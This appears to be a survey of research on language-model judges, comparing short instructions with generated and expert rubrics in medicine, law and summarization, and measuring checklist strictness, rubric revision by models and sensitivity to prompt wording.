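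Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, tried a more elaborate process. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics, and the system keeps the one that best separates a strong model's responses from a weak model's. GPT-5.1 then writes deliberately flawed responses to find faults that the rubric doesn't penalize. It also writes a response that satisfies every criterion, and a separate reviewer looks for anything still missing. After two rounds of additions and deletions, the rubrics picked the preferred response in 59.8% of the RubricBench pairs whose scores differed clearly. Tkachenko and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the benchmark's difficulty.

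The process did bring rubrics closer to expert ones on four other benchmarks, though agreement was still modest. Rankings of eight models' responses based on its rubrics had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with rankings based on the experts' rubrics, up from 0.36 for the first drafts.

Giving a model human-written material seems to help more reliably than having a model revise the rubric again. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that when a model was shown human rubrics for similar medical questions, its own rubric produced scores closer to those from human rubrics. Han and Kim had a model rewrite rubrics to make them clearer, but this did not make judges agree more closely with people. They also cite cases where a model's additions to the criteria did harm.

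### Where self-written criteria become unreliable

A model can write sensible criteria but be unable to apply them. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested these two abilities separately, using a framework called GER-Eval. Five models from the GPT-4o generation wrote criteria for four kinds of text, usually five to eight criteria at a time, and then used them to score outputs.

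When GPT-4o wrote criteria for summaries of biomedical papers without seeing examples, every distinct criterion corresponded to one that people had used. But different models disagreed when they applied the same criteria. The table shows the range of intraclass correlations among the five models across the criteria.

| Who wrote the criteria | Conversations | Biomedical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 to 0.81 | -0.02 to 0.19 |
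| GPT-4o | 0.40 to 0.78 | 0.00 to 0.19 |

The models agreed fairly well on qualities such as coherence and depth for conversations, but on almost nothing for biomedical summaries. There, the intraclass correlation was 0.00 for GPT-4o's criterion on the use of terminology and 0.16 for its criterion on accuracy.

The models also judged these summaries poorly when given human criteria. With the dataset's own rubric and no examples, their scores correlated with human scores at -0.09 to 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for conversations. So the low agreement isn't specific to self-written criteria. The models may have lacked the knowledge to check the summaries, or the summaries may have been too similar in quality to tell apart. Siro and colleagues don't report how well scores from self-written criteria matched human scores, which would be the more direct test.

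### Learning the criteria from human choices

Support Vector Rubrics, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, nearly closes the gap on RubricBench without anyone writing rubrics by hand. Its criteria come from 36,591 pairs in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. For each pair, a model sees which response people preferred and proposes criteria that the preferred response meets better. The system merges these into a bank of about 1,000 criteria and learns when each one matters. To compare two responses, it calculates

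$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i w_i z_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the relevance of criterion i to the request, which a small network estimates from the request's wording. The weight $w_i$ is the criterion's general importance, and $z_i$ is the judge's verdict on that criterion, positive if it favors the first response. The first response wins if F is positive. Training adjusts the relevance estimates and weights so that the responses people preferred tend to win. The system then looks for pairs that it still gets wrong or barely gets right, generates similar hard cases, and adds criteria to handle them.

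The system selects six criteria for a new request before seeing the responses. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it reached 82.8%, compared with 83.1% with human rubrics. The same bank also worked with four other judges, and the average over all five was 80.6%.

The weights account for most of the gain. When Sun and colleagues kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%. If one response sticks to what the user asked and the other covers more topics, a model can easily list focus and completeness as criteria, but the verdict depends on which counts for more. The system learned that from tens of thousands of human choices. This is good evidence that models can learn people's priorities from data, but much weaker evidence that a judge can work them out alone.

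There are also reasons to doubt that the system learned the unstated requirements of each task. RubricBench draws some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose text overlapped with the test, but the remaining examples may still reflect the same annotators' habits. On the three general benchmarks, the learned criteria raised accuracy only from 87.0% to 87.2%.

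The system also selected odd criteria on RubricBench. Only 32 of the 45,693 recorded selections were criteria specific to code, and two were specific to science and mathematics. Almost a third came from a group of 33 safety criteria, such as whether a refusal is clear. Yet the judge chose correctly in more than 82% of both the coding and the science pairs. With a single criterion per request, it chose correctly in 81.5% of pairs overall. The system may have picked up a general pattern, perhaps that the less padded response tends to be the correct choice, which would help on a benchmark whose pairs were selected for misleading length and format.

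The judge also made mostly different mistakes with the human rubrics than with the learned criteria. It chose the wrong response in just under 200 pairs with each, and 42 of those pairs were the same, compared with about 33 expected if the errors were unrelated. With the learned criteria, the judge sometimes overlooked whether a response had done the task at all. For example, it preferred the suggestions for the self-introduction because the list was well organized.

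The human rubrics also had faults. For a request to write a light novel, the verdict depended on whether the response named a specific breakfast item. For a short email reply, the human rubric rewarded a longer response that raised topics the user hadn't asked for. Sun and colleagues attribute 18 of the 42 shared errors to matters of taste, 19 to criteria that the judge couldn't apply reliably, and five to probable mistakes in the labels.

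## How do short instructions compare with rubrics in medicine and law?

In law, a rubric written for the task raises a judge model's agreement with expert graders far more than a detailed rubric does for summaries or ordinary essays. The same seems to be true in medicine, but the evidence is weaker because the main comparison used artificial test cases and only one family of open models. A short instruction can still work quite well in law when the model only has to rank answers.

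### What physicians' criteria contain

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, has a separate checklist for each conversation. In one conversation, a user is in labor at a small rural health post with no surgery unit and asks what to do if there are complications. Physicians wrote 14 criteria for grading the response. It earns 10 points for telling the user that the staff will arrange an urgent transfer and 9 for mentioning warning signs such as heavy bleeding. It loses 10 points if it recommends a maneuver that a person in labor can't perform on herself.

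The score is calculated like the one for the checklist about Marta's story, except that some criteria have negative points. The positive points for this conversation add up to 75. A response that earns 37 of them but loses 10 for one piece of dangerous advice scores (37 - 10)/75, or 0.36.

Even this expert checklist isn't entirely consistent. An answer gains 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in a prolonged labor and loses 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions, so the same sentence could meet both criteria.

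### Medical answers with and without a rubric

*RubricRAG* tested whether Qwen judges of several sizes could tell good medical responses from bad ones. The judges either gave a single score with no rubric or checked one of three sets of criteria: five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria shared across many conversations, or the physicians' criteria for the specific question. They were most accurate with the question-specific criteria, and more accurate with the shared criteria than with no rubric. With broader criteria, good and bad responses often met the same items and tied.

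However, the test cases favored question-specific criteria. Physicians wrote the good responses, and a Qwen model wrote the bad ones by answering each question while following criteria from other, randomly chosen questions. Such a response will usually fail a checklist for the actual question, though it may still look accurate and clear. An ordinary bad response is more likely to address the question but get something wrong, which is harder to catch with or without a rubric.

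The researchers also had Qwen3-14B write its own rubrics for 300 questions. A smaller Qwen judge used these rubrics to score physicians' responses, and the researchers compared the scores with those from the physicians' rubrics.

| How the model wrote the rubric | Rank correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| From the conversation alone | 0.43 | -0.04 |
| With rubrics for random other questions | 0.47 | 0.40 |
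| After training on physicians' rubrics | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| With rubrics for similar questions | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Physicians' own rubrics | 1 | 0.37 |

The negative average in the first row probably comes from the model assigning negative points to good behavior. For the labor question, it attached -5 points to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", so a response that avoids this loses points. All five of its negative criteria have this fault. The positive and negative points both add up to 17, so a response that meets every criterion scores 0. When given rubrics for similar questions as examples, the model made the mistake in only one of 12 criteria. Part of the gap between generated and physicians' rubrics therefore comes from sign errors rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

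A strong judge can apply physicians' criteria about as well as physicians do. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) notes that GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians on HealthBench's consensus criteria fell within the range of physicians' agreement with one another. This doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 would have graded without the criteria. A better test would have a strong judge grade the same medical responses with and without the criteria, then compare both sets of scores with physicians' overall grades.

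### Law exams with and without a rubric

Nagl reviewed 19 studies of automatic grading of open-ended legal answers and concluded that a rubric written for the task does the most to raise agreement with human graders. Only three of the studies had the same models grade student exams both with and without such a rubric, and two of those three used some of the same exam scripts.

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested the most models of the three studies. It had 27 models grade German law students' solutions to two cases, with 71 take-home papers in criminal law and 16 timed mock exams in public law. The minimal prompt contained little more than the grading range and the output format. The other prompts added the instructor's general guidance together with a rubric, a sample solution or both. The table shows agreement with the human grades, measured by quadratic weighted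 kappa.

| Judge | Exam | Minimal prompt | Rubric | Sample solution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Criminal | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | Public | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Criminal | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.1 | Criminal | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | Public | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

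The first two judges gained far more than any judge in the experiments on summaries and TOEFL essays. Some of the gain over the minimal prompt may come from the instructor's guidance, but the last two columns both include it, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. Adding the rubric to the sample solution raised GPT-5's kappa by 0.21 in criminal law and 0.12 in public law. But in Lin's experiment with Taiwanese exams, criteria added almost nothing once the judges had the official answer. The results probably differ because a sample solution to a long legal case shows what a complete answer contains but not how much each part is worth.

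The rubric may also have helped the judges use an unusual scale. German law grades run from 0 to 18, with 4 as a pass, and graders almost never give more than 15. But shifts in scale can't explain everything, because Al Zubaer and colleagues found broadly similar results with Pearson correlation, which ignores them.

The rubric didn't help every strong model. In public law, GPT-5.1 had the highest kappa of all 27 models with the minimal prompt, and did worse with every addition to that prompt.

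The public law results are also less precise than they look. They come from 16 scripts on a single case, and a third of GPT-5's grades were at least two points away from the instructor's, despite a kappa of 0.91. In an earlier study of the same scripts, which Nagl summarizes, a point scheme also helped human graders agree, reducing the spread between them from 5.25 points to 2.94.

The third comparison, by Cope and colleagues, covers 205 student submissions from four American law school finals. According to Nagl, GPT-5's scores correlated with the professors' grades at 0.66 to 0.80 without detailed guidance, and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. Since these are correlations, the rubric improved how GPT-5 ranked the students, not just the level of its scores. Having GPT-5 score each rubric element separately, or compare exams in pairs using the rubric, gave no further improvement.

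### How far legal experts agree

Legal experts often disagree about the same answer. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide in 1968, the intraclass correlation was 0.58 for a single professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17. In a German study, 15 or 16 graders who had a model solution but no point scheme marked each of 15 exam scripts. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on the 18-point scale.

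GPT-5's correlations of 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric are therefore roughly what one might expect from a second professor, or better. The comparison is loose because the exams differ and a total over several questions is more reliable than the grade for one essay. Still, GPT-5 may already have graded like an ordinary second professor without the rubric, while the rubric brought its grades closer to those of the professor who wrote it. Rubrics may help in law partly because they show what a particular examiner rewards, which even an excellent lawyer couldn't know from the question.

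General criteria can work fairly well if the judge also has a solution to the case. In *BenGER* (2026), a test based on German legal cases, a judge grades each answer out of 100 using the same scheme for every case. For example, the scheme gives up to 15 points for legal knowledge and 3 for language. Only the reference solution is specific to the case. Nagl reports a correlation of 0.76 between the judge's scores and the average grade of three human reviewers.

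The reviewers' intraclass correlation was 0.63. If their disagreement was random error, an error-free judge would correlate at about 0.91 with their average. The judge therefore had room to improve, though the study doesn't show how much a case-specific rubric would help.

Lawyers agree somewhat more on narrow yes/no questions. On criteria for legal research, pairs of attorneys had a kappa of 0.64. Three model judges reached 0.71 to 0.73 against the majority of three attorneys, which is easier to match than a single attorney. Agreement can be lower in medicine, and it was very low among the three mental health experts mentioned earlier.

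### When a short comparison beat an expert rubric

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for a short instruction in expert work. It used 30 tasks representing the work of large American law firms, with rubrics by legal experts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality, following prompts that asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on qualities such as precision and nuance. For each task, 51 lawyers either scored answers with the rubric or simply chose the better of two.

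The lawyers chose the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of pairs, but their rubric scores ranked it first in only 54.2%, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

Eight model judges showed the same pattern. Their prompt for comparing pairs of answers was close to a generic instruction. It included the request and the documents, and its only criterion was which answer "better satisfies the task".

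| Judge | Choosing between two answers | Scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

But the intended order is a poor substitute for expert judgment. The answer from the higher level was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so a judge that always picked the longer answer would beat every judge in the table. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 pairs again after Claude rewrote the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. The share who chose the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

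If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the effect of length is half of that drop, or 13.3 points, which is about two thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. Some of this preference for longer answers may be reasonable, since a longer legal answer can contain more useful analysis.

When using the rubrics, GPT-5.4 also deducted more points from the better answers, perhaps because longer answers contain more to criticize. Its average rubric scores put the excellent level above the intermediate one in 37% of the tasks with deductions and 83% without them, compared with 70% when it chose between pairs. Across all three combinations of levels, rubric scores without deductions and pairwise choices were equally accurate, at about 71%, so the short instruction had no overall advantage for GPT-5.4 once deductions were removed.

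The results also don't separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of comparing answers. The judges compared pairs only with a generic instruction and scored single answers only with the rubric.

Many of the criteria also did little to help tell the answers apart. When lawyers scored two answers from different levels, about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) proposes pruning such lists by using judges' outputs to estimate how reliably each criterion can be measured and how much information it adds, then keeping a limited set. This could remove criteria that every answer meets, but it can't add a quality that the original list left out. Judges may also be consistent on a criterion that a lawyer wouldn't consider important.

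### Why agreement may not be enough for an exam grade

Nagl, who develops rubric judges, argues that a legal examiner applies a stated standard to an answer and must be able to justify the grade, rather than predict what another grader would say. Under German law, examiners must apply their own standards equally to every exam answer and give the candidate the essential reasons for the grade. They may not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, even if it differs from the model solution. A judge given a one-sentence instruction could match every past grade and still leave a student unable to find out which standard it had applied.

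This argument strongly supports stating criteria in advance, but gives less support for making them long. Candidates have no right to a justification of every point, and the examiner may depart from a point scheme. Nagl acknowledges that the law doesn't require any particular design. A short list of criteria with written reasons might be enough, provided a human examiner reads the script and decides the grade.

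Even with a stated standard, a judge can miss the errors that matter most. In a Polish study, a language model judge with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examination committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

A rubric can also be unfair to a good answer. Suppose it gives 4 points for deciding whether a claim is admissible and 6 for analyzing the claim. A student who makes a defensible case that the claim is inadmissible may never reach the analysis, and a grader that only adds up points would give 4 out of 10. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader on alternative solutions like this one.

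## When does a detailed rubric make the verdict worse?

A detailed rubric makes a judge's verdicts worse mainly when it includes requirements that a good output doesn't need to meet, especially when one failed check is enough to fail the whole output. But a judge given only a short instruction instead of a rubric often overlooks what an output has left out.

### One overall verdict against ten checks

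In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found both effects with the same judges, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Two of their datasets, RAGTruth and SummEdits, have human labels. They took 160 answers and summaries that models wrote from a given source from RAGTruth, and 146 summaries of conversations from SummEdits. Human annotators had marked half of each sample as faithful to the source.

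Sonnet either gave a free-form verdict (pass or fail, with no checklist) or answered a checklist of 3, 6 or 10 yes/no questions. Opus wrote the questions to fit any item in the dataset. An output passed only if every answer was yes. The last column is balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates before it.

| Dataset | Instruction | Faithful outputs passed | Unfaithful outputs caught | Balanced accuracy |
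|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Free-form | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| RAGTruth | 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| RAGTruth | 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 75.9% |
| RAGTruth | 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68.1% |
| SummEdits | Free-form | 91.1% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| SummEdits | 3 checks | 86.3% | 77.4% | 81.9% |
| SummEdits | 6 checks | 79.5% | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| SummEdits | 10 checks | 76.7% | 83.6% | 80.2% |

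On SummEdits, the longer checklists mostly replaced one kind of error with another, accepting fewer false summaries but rejecting more good ones. Someone who worries more about false summaries might prefer the ten checks. On RAGTruth, the ten checks would be a bad choice, because going from three checks to ten lowered the share of faithful outputs judged correctly by 36 points and raised the share of unfaithful ones judged correctly by fewer than three.

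A few checks caused most of the damage on RAGTruth. One ruled out any inference beyond what the source "directly supports" and wrongly failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions, depending on the run. Only 13 or 14 of the 40 passed the whole checklist, so this check alone would have failed about four fifths of the rest.

In one case, a user asked why Oracle has two CEOs. According to the source passages, the founder, Larry Ellison, had stepped down and Mark Hurd and Safra Catz had replaced him. A response gave this as the reason, and both the annotators and the free-form judge accepted it. With the ten checks, the judge failed the response for going beyond the source. A strict reader could defend that verdict, since the passages explain why Oracle needed a new chief executive but not why it chose two. The ten checks were therefore worse by the annotators' standard, which allowed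 light inference, but a company that wanted no inference might set a stricter standard.

The format of the checks also mattered. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful outputs. In that format, one doubtful inference apparently didn't outweigh everything else.

### What the short instruction missed

Asgari and colleagues got the opposite result on their third dataset, where a free-form verdict was too lenient. They invented 12 cloud computing systems and listed the settings of each in an inventory. Every system had two planted security problems that a report had to mention, and several minor ones that it could leave out. The dataset had 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones. A flawed report omitted a required finding, included an invented one, assigned a finding to the wrong part of the system or exaggerated a finding's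 impact.

Under the free-form instruction, the three judges decided whether each report was "a correct findings report for this environment". They all passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed every report with a missing finding, Haiku passed 83.3% of them, and Opus 75.0%. With six hand-written checks for each system, Sonnet caught every flawed report and passed about 96% of the correct ones.

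Part of this difference comes from information the free-form judge didn't have. In one system, anyone on the internet could read a folder of payroll files in one storage account, and access logging was off on both that account and another. A correct report had to mention the logging gap on the first account but not the one on the second. Nothing in the inventory or the instruction distinguished the two gaps.

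The hand-written checks also had an advantage because the researchers who wrote them had planted the flaws. In a later test, the researchers added one more real security problem to each inventory. The six checks caught none of the reports that omitted it, because none of the checks covered it.

Naming completeness in the instruction helped only partly. In another condition, the judges rated each report from 1 to 5 on groundedness, completeness and actionability. When a report needed at least a 4 on each to pass, Sonnet still passed 58.3% of the reports that were missing a finding. When the cutoff was 5, it passed none of these, but it also passed only 56.2% of the correct reports. The other judges applied the top score very differently. At the same cutoff, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports and Opus passed 79.2%.

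Judges have the same weakness with medical notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 495 pairs of clinical notes that differed in one fact. In 293 pairs, one note omitted a fact established in the consultation transcript. In the other 202, one note contained an added or altered fact. They tried eight simple judge designs with a model from OpenAI's GPT family and measured how often the flawed note got the lower score, counting ties as half. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, where 0.50 is chance.

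Telling the judge to also look for missing information raised the omission figure by only 0.04 to 0.08. With that instruction, the judge in the yes/no designs flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes.

A longer checklist did not solve the problem either. With about 25 generated questions per consultation, the judge scored 0.65 on omissions, barely above the best simple design, and 0.74 on added or altered facts, below all eight simple designs.

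Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each appeared in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and another caught 36.9% with a rate of 6.2%, so both still missed most omissions. The judges in the eight simple designs answered without reasoning first, so a judge that reasons may do better.

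A short instruction works fairly well for finding false statements, because the judge can compare each statement with the source. It works poorly for finding omissions, especially if only the person who set the task knows what the output had to include.

### Why unnecessary checks cost so much

A checklist can grow without becoming too strict. Sonnet caught 52.1% of the flawed reports with two of the six hand-written checks, 74.0% with four, and 100% with all six, while the share of correct reports that passed stayed the same.

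Generated checks did far worse. Opus wrote twelve for each system after seeing only the inventory, and Sonnet passed 4.2% of the correct reports when it used them. With only the four checks that Opus ranked as most important, Sonnet still passed just 20.8%. Nearly all the checks that failed correct reports required something the task didn't, such as advice to close the public folder. Nobody had told Opus that such advice was optional, and a human expert might also have assumed it was required.

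A few unnecessary checks can do this much damage because every check has to pass. If check i passes a share $p_i$ of good outputs, and the checks make their errors independently, the share of good outputs that pass all k checks is

$$P(\text{pass}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k$$

If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good outputs, and their errors are independent, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of good outputs will pass all ten. Someone who reviewed the checks one at a time might find nothing wrong, since each is right about 95% of good outputs. If the errors aren't independent, the overall pass rate for good outputs can be anywhere from 95%, when all ten checks fail the same outputs, to 50%, when no two fail the same one. For the security reports, the product of the checks' pass rates came within two points of the actual pass rate across 12 versions of the rubrics.

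Allowing a report to pass with one "no" reduces the damage. When Asgari and colleagues did this with another generated rubric, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%. But this looser rule also lets through flaws that only one check catches. In the system with the payroll files, the hand-written checklist caught five flawed reports, and the looser rule would have passed four of them because each had failed only one check.

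Generated rubrics can also make verdicts worse when the judge adds up points instead of requiring every check to pass. The method in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* adds up weighted criteria, and GPT-4o did worse on JudgeBench with rubrics written from the request alone than with no rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites this drop to warn that a generated rubric may be worse than none. Even an expert rubric can worsen the verdicts of a judge that gives only an overall score, as it did when Gemini 1.5 Flash graded TOEFL essays.

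### What happens when a model improves the rubric

Asgari and colleagues found that asking a model to review a rubric for gaps and ambiguity, a natural way to fix a bad one, made good rubrics much worse over four rounds. The original hand-written checks passed 97.2% of the correct reports in a larger set of 108. After Opus revised the checks, they passed 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. They passed 5.6% after Haiku revised them and 63.9% after Sonnet did.

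The revised checklist for the system with the payroll files required each report to recommend a fix, mention the logging gap on both accounts, and mention at least one minor weakness. None of the correct reports did any of these things, so they all failed.

Revision also removed useful checks. The researchers showed Opus a set of 36 reports, labeled only as pass or fail, and let it correct a generated rubric that passed 5.6% of the correct reports. The corrected rubric passed about 80%. It also included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. This question caught all the omissions that the hand-written checks had missed.

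When Opus was asked to review the corrected rubric without labels, it deleted the open question for nearly every system, in one case calling it "vague". The rubric then caught only 25.0% of those omissions in one run and 8.3% in another, down from 100%. For the system with the payroll files, Opus objected that the question hinted at password or key weaknesses that didn't exist. The extended inventory, which Opus hadn't seen, contained such a weakness, a set of account keys that nobody had changed for 400 days.

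To find out which checks were useful, Asgari and colleagues split responsibility for each rejected report equally among the checks that rejected it. When three checks reject a report, each gets a third of the credit if the report was flawed, or a third of the blame if it was correct. This split equals the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among players. If only one check rejects a flawed report, it has a unique catch, and deleting that check would let the report pass.

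Of the 186 checks that the models deleted, 78 had caught a bad report that no other check caught, and only two had contributed to failing a good one. The models were removing necessary checks and keeping those that failed good reports. Having a model write its own test reports didn't expose the problem. In one such loop, the judge's verdicts matched the model's intended verdicts on at least 71 of 72 tests, but the rubric still failed 94% of the correct reports because the test reports followed the same mistaken standard as the rubric.

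Limiting revision to deleting or merging checks avoided most of the harm, though on SummEdits it still lowered the pass rate for faithful summaries from 78.4% to 70.6%. Another method used a set of rules for accepting changes. The rules protected checks that came from people or labels, blocked the deletion of any check that caught an error the others missed, and rejected new checks that failed a correct report. Under these rules, the rubric stayed within five points of its starting quality in nine of ten tests on the security reports.

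Labels helped on RAGTruth too. After Opus had seen 48 labeled outputs, its ten checks passed 71.4% of the faithful outputs in the rest of the sample and caught 89.3% of the unfaithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 80.4%. On SummEdits it was 80.0%. Neither is better than the free-form verdict, which scored 84.4% and 83.6% on the full samples. The free-form verdict therefore judged faithfulness about as well as a checklist that a model had corrected using human labels.

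All the judges and revisers were Claude models, and models from another company might add different demands. The security reports were also short and artificial. But the gap between 97% and 6% is far too large to be noise, and changing the judge had little effect. The three models passed 96% to 100% of the correct reports with the hand-written checks and 0% to 4% with the twelve generated ones.

### Grading several criteria in one call

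A judge may also give worse answers when it has to answer many questions at once. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, GPT-4o graded responses to 50 detailed instructions. Human experts had scored each response overall from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about whether it met each requirement. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's grades agreed with the experts' overall scores, measured by Kendall's tau.

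| What GPT-4o did | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Gave one overall score | 0.54 |
| Answered each yes/no question in a separate call | 0.47 |
| Answered all the yes/no questions in one call | 0.34 |

The score in the last two rows is the share of "yes" answers. It gives a minor formatting rule as much weight as the main request, which may explain why the overall score did better. The experts' yes/no answers had a tau of only about 0.54 with their overall scores, so a judge that answered every question as they did would still not have matched those scores closely.

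Putting all the questions in one call made GPT-4o answer yes too often. Its agreement with the experts on individual questions fell from 0.46 with separate calls to 0.17 with a single call. Llama 3.1 70B showed almost the same drop.

Some additions to a rubric helped. On student essays, the researchers combined separate calls with three graded examples and more background on the assignment. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose on every criterion compared with the single-call version, including from 0.44 to 0.55 for word choice in persuasive essays. The additions were less reliable for Llama, whose agreement on the same criterion fell from 0.55 with separate calls alone to 0.51 with the examples and background. An example is usually a safer addition than another criterion, perhaps because it shows the judge what a score means without adding another requirement.

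*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how much a verdict on one criterion depends on the other criteria in the same call. Qwen3-32B, an open model, graded medical conversations from HealthBench one criterion at a time and then with up to ten criteria together. It gave the same verdict both times on 88.7% of the criteria, but every verdict stayed the same in only 36% of the conversations. Random variation can't explain these changes, because repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time.

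Longer lists of criteria caused larger shifts in scores. When Qwen3-32B graded answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4, its scores moved by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria in the same call and 0.36 points with eight. Scores can rise or fall. A smaller Qwen model gave one answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it graded them alone. When it graded them together with readability, comprehension rose to 4 and factual support fell to 2.

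These results show inconsistency, but not necessarily lower accuracy. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1's verdicts slightly more often when it graded criteria one at a time (83.0% against 81.5%), but the smaller Qwen3-8B agreed more often when it graded them together (77.3% against 72.9%). Related criteria may sometimes help a judge interpret a question. Because GPT-4.1 is itself a model, neither comparison shows which method is closer to human judgment.

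### Errors on a single clear criterion

The judge can make mistakes even with a sound criterion and a separate call. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 human-labeled checks from the RuVerBench benchmark. Some checks concerned long research reports, and the others concerned records of AI agents doing programming tasks. The records averaged about 49,000 tokens.

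The best judges were about as accurate as the human annotators. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a balanced accuracy of 94.7% and the annotators 94.5%. On programming records, GPT-5.4 had 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%. The researchers had removed ambiguous and unverifiable criteria beforehand, so judges would probably do worse with an ordinary rubric.

Peng and colleagues found that judges erred mainly in two ways. They accepted outputs that met only part of a criterion, or they added conditions that the criterion didn't contain, such as a particular wording. Because of the second error, even a well-written rubric can become too strict when a judge applies it. On the programming records, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 more often overlooked missing steps.

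Grading four or five criteria in one call lowered the accuracy of every model tested on the programming records, often by ten points or more. The effect on research reports was small and mixed. The programming records are much longer, and their evidence for a single criterion may be scattered across many steps.

Small error rates matter more when a rubric combines many criteria. Suppose a judge has 89.4% balanced accuracy on each check, is equally likely to err in either direction, and makes its errors independently. If a rubric requires an output to pass ten checks, the judge will pass an output that meets all ten only about a third of the time. At 94.7% balanced accuracy, it will do so only 58% of the time.

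## How often does a verdict change when the instruction is reworded?

Rewording a short instruction changes few verdicts when the judge has only two options, but it changes many ratings on a five-point scale, mostly by one point. Verdicts on close cases change most often. A judge's average agreement with people can stay nearly the same even when many of its individual verdicts change.

Prompt sensitivity is how much a judge's verdicts change when the instruction is reworded but its meaning stays the same. For example, a judge should not change any score when "Evaluate the response for logicality" becomes "Rate how logical the response is". The earlier comparisons of short instructions with rubrics were different because a rubric adds information, such as a description of five levels of logicality, and the judge should perhaps score some stories differently as a result. Prompt sensitivity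 matters for short instructions because people usually choose their wording without much thought.

### Judging each item four times

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured prompt sensitivity for 25 judges on 880 items. The judges decided whether a statement was true, rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, picked the more relevant of two passages, or picked the better of two responses. Each task had five short instructions without a rubric, and each item came with two of them. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

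A judge can also change its verdict when it sees exactly the same prompt again, because generating text involves some randomness. To separate this from the effect of the wording, the researchers had each judge grade every item twice under each of its two wordings. Their score is

$$\Delta = \text{agreement between two wordings} - \text{agreement when a wording is repeated}$$

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a summary the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt was identical and 79.2% of the time when the wording changed, a drop of 20.6 percentage points.

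Subtracting same-wording agreement from different-wording agreement can make a noisy judge look stable. Suppose a judge answers "yes" to an item 60% of the time under one wording and 40% of the time under the other. Two answers match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) when the wording is the same and 48% of the time when it differs. The score is only -4 points, even though the more likely verdict has changed from "yes" to "no". Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left out results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time on identical prompts.

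When Haiku ran inside an agent harness, software that lets a model work as an agent, its agreement with itself on coherence fell to 68.4% with the same wording and 56.0% across wordings. The gap between these figures, which measures the effect of rewording, shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though the ratings had become much less stable.

The table gives the average for each task.

| Task | Judge's answer | Judges included | Change in agreement |
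|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | -18.1 points |
| Factual accuracy | Yes or no | 24 | -5.7 points |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | -4.5 points |
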